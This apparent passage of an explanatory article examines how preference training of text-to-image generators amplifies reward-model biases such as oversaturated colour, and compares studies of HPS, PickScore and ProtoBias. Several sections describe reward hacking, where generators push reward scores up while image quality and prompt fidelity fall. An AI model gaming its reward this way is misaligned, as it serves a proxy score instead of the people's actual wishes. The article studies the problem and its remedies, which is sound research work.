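This is the same bell curve with its centre moved by b/β. If b is 0.2, an image one standard deviation more saturated wins only 55% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, the average moves by 0.2/0.1, or two standard deviations. A typical image from the trained generator is more saturated than about 98% of the images the original would make from the same prompt.

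This would be hard to see in a vote between the two generators. If nothing else had changed, people with exactly this taste would choose the trained generator's image about 60% of the time, which would look like an ordinary, modest improvement.

The formula also covers features that are either present or absent. In Linus Lee's waterfall example, 60% of voters prefer the picture with a rainbow, so its odds of winning are 1.5. Training multiplies the odds that a rainbow appears by 1.5 to the power 1/β, which is about 58 when β is 0.1. Rainbows would then go from 2% of waterfall pictures to just over half.

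Developers can skip the separate reward model and train the generator directly on pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO's formula comes from solving the p* equation for r and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry model, so its ideal endpoint is also p* and the amplification still applies.

Salience bias can be amplified even without preference training, if the next generator is trained on generated images that people picked. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, model a person who picks one image from a set with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the image's reward. If the set is large, each round of retraining on these picks multiplies an image's probability by roughly exp(r), so ten rounds have about the same effect as preference training with β = 0.1. Mixing in real photographs would weaken this effect. They also find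 that when several generators train on each other's output, more human selection can leave a generator further from its own users' preferences.

### What the calculation assumes

Training may never reach its endpoint, the shift of two standard deviations. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) set the penalty weight to only 0.01 but reported results after just 100 to 500 training steps. They also rescaled the rewards for each prompt, which changes the effect of a given β, so the 0.1 in the example shouldn't be taken as typical. The bell curve must also be inaccurate at the extremes, because HSV saturation can't go above 1.

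Independence is the least realistic assumption. Suppose the reward also rises by c for each standard deviation of fidelity, and saturation and fidelity have a correlation of ρ among the original generator's images. The average saturation then shifts by

(b + ρc) / β

With b = 0, c = 0.3, ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, saturation still rises by 1.5 standard deviations, although it has no weight in the reward. An increase in the strength of a generator's colours during training is therefore weak evidence that its reward model favours strong colour.

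Misplaced credit changes how much training improves attributes other than saturation. In the leaderboard example, the true values are 0.1 for colour and 0.3 for fidelity. Under the same assumptions, training on a reward with those values raises saturation by 2.5 standard deviations and fidelity by 3.5. A reward that ignores fidelity and gives colour 0.25 also raises saturation by 2.5, but it raises fidelity by only 1.25. Even that gain depends on colour and fidelity staying linked in images far more saturated than the original ones, and a generator can easily learn to add orange without improving the boats.

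### When liking peaks and then falls

People in de Ridder and colleagues' experiments liked extra colour only up to a point. A reward with a peak can be written as

r = bz − ½kz²

which is highest at z = b/k. After training, the average saturation is b/(β + k). If b and k are both 0.2, liking peaks one standard deviation above the original average. With β at 0.1 the average moves to 0.67, and with β at 0.01 it moves to 0.95. It never passes the peak, however weak the penalty. The images do become more alike, because the spread shrinks as β falls.

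This protection works only if the reward model has learned the whole curve. If few of its training pairs included oversaturated images, it may have learned a straight line with a slope of 0.2. Training would then move the average to 2, one standard deviation beyond the peak. The reward would rise by 0.4, but people would like these images no more, on average, than the original generator's. Further training would raise the score again and make the images worse. This is overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while the quality people want levels off or falls.

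### Two reward models with opposite leanings

Quick side-by-side votes do not always seem to teach reward models to prefer vivid images. PickScore should show such a preference clearly if they did, because its training votes came from volunteers with no instructions about what to value. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. The study generated 16 versions of each picture, had a reward model choose the best and worst, and trained the generator on those pairs with DPO. HPSv2 led to bright light, rich detail and vivid colours, whereas PickScore led to dim light, simple compositions and muted colours.

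The effect depended on the generator. BrushNet already made vibrant images, and HPSv2 made them unnaturally bright. FLUX.1 Fill made plainer ones, and HPSv2 improved them. GPT-4's ratings on one of the two test sets fit this description:

| Reward model used to choose the pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
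| Average ranking from all the reward models | 82.2 | 84.6 |

Shen and colleagues describe the leanings from example pictures that compare the HPSv2 and PickScore results with each other but not with the original generator's. "Dim" could therefore partly mean dimmer than HPSv2's results. Their scores suggest that there was also a shift from the original generator, at least for BrushNet. Training it with PickScore lowered its HPSv2 score below the starting value on both test sets. With FLUX.1 Fill, PickScore training slightly raised the HPSv2 score, so training with one reward model doesn't always lower the score from the other.

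This is enough to reject the claim that all comparison data teach reward models to prefer vivid images. It also makes it less likely that high-guidance images were popular in Pick-a-Pic because of their colour. When Kirstain and colleagues varied the guidance scale, PickScore's rankings closely followed people's. PickScore can therefore reward what people liked about high-guidance images, even though it seems to favour muted images when the settings are equal. Both results would make sense if people liked high-guidance images for their better-formed objects and closer match to the prompt.

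HPSv2's leaning may come more from Wu and colleagues' instructions, which put appearance first, and from their rewritten prompts than from quick viewing. But the two reward models also learned from images made by different generators. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers would have to collect votes on the same image pairs under both sets of instructions and train the same network on each set of votes.

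### Images that are meant to be unattractive

A reward model may favour conventionally attractive images in general and still score a less attractive one higher when the prompt asks for it. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 captions of everyday photographs. A language model rewrote each caption to ask for two to four qualities that people usually avoid, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or missing detail. The study generated one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten one, then checked which image each reward model scored higher for the rewritten prompt.

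On unusual prompts, HPSv3 chose the image that matched the prompt only 38.1% of the time, worse than guessing. HPSv2.1 chose it 56.5% of the time and PickScore 85.1%. CLIP and BLIP, which had no preference training, chose it 91.3% and 96.5% of the time, so preference training probably caused the lower scores of the reward models built on them.

A language model decided which image was correct, though its judgments agreed well with people's. The test also makes PickScore look better than it is. Judging by the reported scores, the unattractive image was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a reward model that favoured dim, muted pictures would do well without using the prompt.

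Guo and colleagues repeated the test on 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects. For each photograph, a generator made a clean image from a caption that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored the photograph and the clean image against a caption that included the effect. The clean image scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for effects that imitate damaged film.

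Strong colour alone doesn't get a high score from HPSv3 either. The model gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, with its bright orange sky, 5.23, while attractive AI-generated images can score between 10 and 15. When the prompt asked for anger, it picked the angry face over the happy one only 19% of the time. HPSv3 is biased towards polished and cheerful pictures, and vividness is at most one part of that bias.

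Generators trained on such scores can acquire the same bias. When DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1 trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP, was given the unattractive prompt, its image matched that prompt better than an image made from the original caption in only about 36% of cases, significantly less often than with FLUX.1 [dev]. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with PickScore did about as well as its base model by this measure, although its images for the unattractive prompts were more attractive than the base model's. FLUX.1 Krea did best of the FLUX models.

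### The 2026 studies of reward hacking

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different rewards on the same generator, Janus-Pro, in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. When trained with HPS, the generator produced images with vibrant backgrounds and unrealistic, oversaturated colours. HPS and aesthetic scores rose while measures of whether the right objects were in the right places fell. The researchers plot only the first 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards. When an object detector supplied the reward, the generator made simpler scenes centred on the requested objects.

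This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing premise 4 for colour, but Hong and colleagues judged the saturation by eye. HPS training also raised GPT-4o's rating of the images' realism from 0.36 to 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1. Either the colours didn't lower the rating, or better objects outweighed them.

Distorted objects, including duplicated limbs and impossible tennis rackets, appeared under every reward. The researchers tested the reward models on 202 pairs in which one image had such faults and the other didn't. HPS gave the faultless image the higher score in 53% of pairs, and an aesthetics predictor did so in 42%. ImageReward was the best existing reward model, at 68%. A generator can therefore raise most of these scores without fixing such faults.

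Kao and colleagues give an example from training with HPSv3. The prompt was for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The trained generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 scored the result highly. Whether optimisation seems to have helped can depend on the benchmark. On two benchmarks of how well images follow short prompts, HPSv3 training lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5's score from 61.0 to 58.8 (UniGenBench++) and raised it from 65.3 to 68.8 (TIIF).

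Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trace part of the problem to differences between prompts. When they generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, the highest scores varied widely between prompts. A faithful picture of fog may never score as high as a picture of a carnival. Common training methods push both towards the same target, so once the picture of fog is as good as it can be, its score can rise only if it looks less like fog. The damage comes from having no stopping point suited to each prompt, not from the target itself, which is usually a constant in the formula and doesn't change the direction of training.

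Ba and colleagues also argue that "weak" reward models, which predict human choices less accurately, are easier to exploit. That is plausible for faults that voters would notice, but if voters themselves overvalue colour, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will overvalue it too.

### Inherited faults and added ones

A reward model may score a flawed image highly because voters like the flaw or because of an error introduced after the votes were collected. A developer can find out which by collecting new votes on images from the trained generator. If voters still choose the oversaturated harbour, the reward model has learned their preference, but if they reject it, the error arose in the model or its training.

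Some errors are already present in the underlying network. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) introduces ProtoBias, a test that pairs a correct image of an unusual example with an incorrect image of a typical one. For a prompt about a bird on a rock near a tree stump, the correct image might show a penguin in the right position and the incorrect one a robin on the other side of the stump. Six people judged 900 pairs, and the majority chose the correct image in 82% to 91% of them, depending on the subject.

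The table sets these results beside those of Guo and colleagues. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

| Model | Chose the unattractive image when the prompt asked for it | Chose the correct, less typical image in ProtoBias |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 91% | 25–32% |
| PickScore | 85% | 31–34% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 48–62% |
| HPSv2 (2.1 in the first test) | 57% | 25–38% |
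| HPSv3 | 38% | Not tested |

CLIP does very well on unattractive images and very badly on penguins. PickScore and HPSv2 also do poorly on penguins, but voters need not be the cause, since CLIP makes the same errors and wasn't trained on votes. HPSv2.1 does poorly on unattractive images and CLIP doesn't, so preference training introduced that fault. The annotators' instructions and the choice of pairs could be as responsible for it as the annotators' taste.

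ProtoBias doesn't test vividness. The correct and incorrect images had almost identical scores on an automatic measure of image quality, and Roy and colleagues didn't compare their saturation. It is still a reason not to blame voters for everything a reward model gets wrong. Researchers could run the same check for colour by raising the saturation of ordinary photographs and seeing whether CLIP's scores go up as much as HPSv2's.

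The selection of training data can add further faults. An aesthetics model selected the photographs in HPD v3, so HPSv3 was probably trained on few with deliberate grain or blur, which may be one reason it scores such images so low. Guo and colleagues also point out that training only on pairs with very high agreement discards the disagreements that would reveal unconventional tastes.

Optimisation then produces images outside the range the reward model learned from. Voters have never compared harbours at twice the usual saturation, so the model's score for one is an extrapolation. The tennis rackets in Hong and colleagues' experiment are good evidence that this matters, because training against an object detector also produced distorted objects, even though the detector doesn't learn from preferences between images.

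The training method can also damage the generator. Lee and colleagues report that preference training on Krea 2 often made both images in a pair less likely, especially the rejected one. This satisfies the DPO formula, which depends only on the gap between the two likelihoods. But the lost probability shifted to other images, and the generator drifted from what it had learned earlier and began to produce fine-grained artefacts. Lee and colleagues changed the formula to reduce the drift.

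### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to raise β. Increasing it from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces the shift in the earlier example from two standard deviations to half of one, but it also shrinks every improvement, including better boats, by the same factor.

Using several rewards at once can cancel opposite biases. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the average ranking came close to the better of HPSv2 and PickScore for both generators, without anyone having to know in advance which reward model suited which generator. This requires running every reward model on every candidate image. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the models share, and Hong and colleagues found that adding the object detector to HPS still left oversaturated images.

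Ba and colleagues avoid averaging. For each prompt, they generate a set of images and keep those that no other image matches or beats on every reward. Training then moves the other images towards the ones they kept. This gives every prompt its own target, so foggy images are compared with other foggy images. The resulting images won nearly 80% of comparisons in human evaluations, but only 17% of them beat the original generator's on all four rewards at once. The method also requires many extra images and, for weaker reward models, a vision-language model to detect early signs of collapse.

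A rubric replaces one overall score with separate questions. For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues broke each prompt into requirements that a judge model could check. For the harbour prompt, these might be fog, dawn and boats. The orange image would fail on fog, however attractive its sky. The team used this reward alongside others for general aesthetics, legible text and well-formed objects, but don't report how much each contributed.

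Kao and colleagues report results for a fixed set of 20 rules that applies to every prompt. A program derived the rules and their weights from only 256 pairs of images, in two to four hours on four graphics processors. Training with rules learned from HPSv3's data raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's UniGenBench++ score to 62.7, whereas training with HPSv3 itself had lowered it to 58.8. In a small human test with 20 prompts, people chose the rule-trained generator's image from four options 44.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. The heavy computation comes later, because a judge model has to answer 20 questions about every image, so a training run with 40,000 images would need 800,000 answers.

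These rules come from the same kind of votes as ordinary reward models, so one of them could reward bright colour. But they are written in plain language, so a developer who finds such a rule can delete it or limit it to suitable prompts.

To address this, Hong and colleagues built an artefact detector by using about 200 example images to refine the instructions to a vision-language model. The detector scored the faultless image higher in 80% of their test pairs. Adding it to HPS raised GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered its aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. The researchers attribute the lower aesthetic rating to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, a developer who looked only at aesthetic scores would have rejected the more realistic generator.

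Diversity terms address Linus Lee's concern about whole bodies of images, because they score a group of images together. Krea 2 comes with a language model that expands short prompts into detailed ones. Lee and colleagues rewarded this expander when the images from one prompt differed from each other, as measured by an image-recognition network. When they gave this reward too little weight, the expander quickly settled into less varied results. They applied the reward only to the expander, not to the image generator.

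A diversity term could also miss a shift in colour. In the calculation with a straight-line reward, average saturation rises by two standard deviations but the spread stays the same, so the images differ from one another as much as before, even though nearly all of them are more colourful. To catch this, a developer would have to compare average saturation with that of the original generator's images or of photographs of similar scenes.

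### What detection rates say about the glossy look

Optimisation has probably not made every current generator garish, because people struggle to recognise generated images. The research group Epoch AI found that people spot images from recent models 54% of the time, which is close to chance. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) also found 54%, with 165 participants and hand-picked Midjourney images.

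Suppose that half the pictures in a test are photographs, that viewers are right 54% of the time overall, and that generated images differ from photographs only in average saturation. A viewer who made perfect use of saturation would be right 54% of the time if the averages were 0.2 standard deviations apart, and 84% of the time if they were two standard deviations apart. This rough calculation suggests that either the recent images in such tests are far less than two standard deviations more saturated than photographs, or people don't treat strong colour as a sign of AI. Phone cameras also strengthen colours, so viewers may well see nothing odd in a strongly coloured picture.

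How well people detect AI-generated images also depends heavily on which images they see. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found an accuracy of 62% over about 287,000 judgments in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes* describes an experiment in which people were much more accurate when nobody had selected the images beforehand. A selected set can show that a generator is able to produce natural colours, but not which colours it produces by default.

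A detection test also doesn't cover illustrations, posters or fantasy scenes, where nobody expects a photograph and a house style could be strongest. It measures only whether a picture passes as real, so it can't show whether the picture matches the request.
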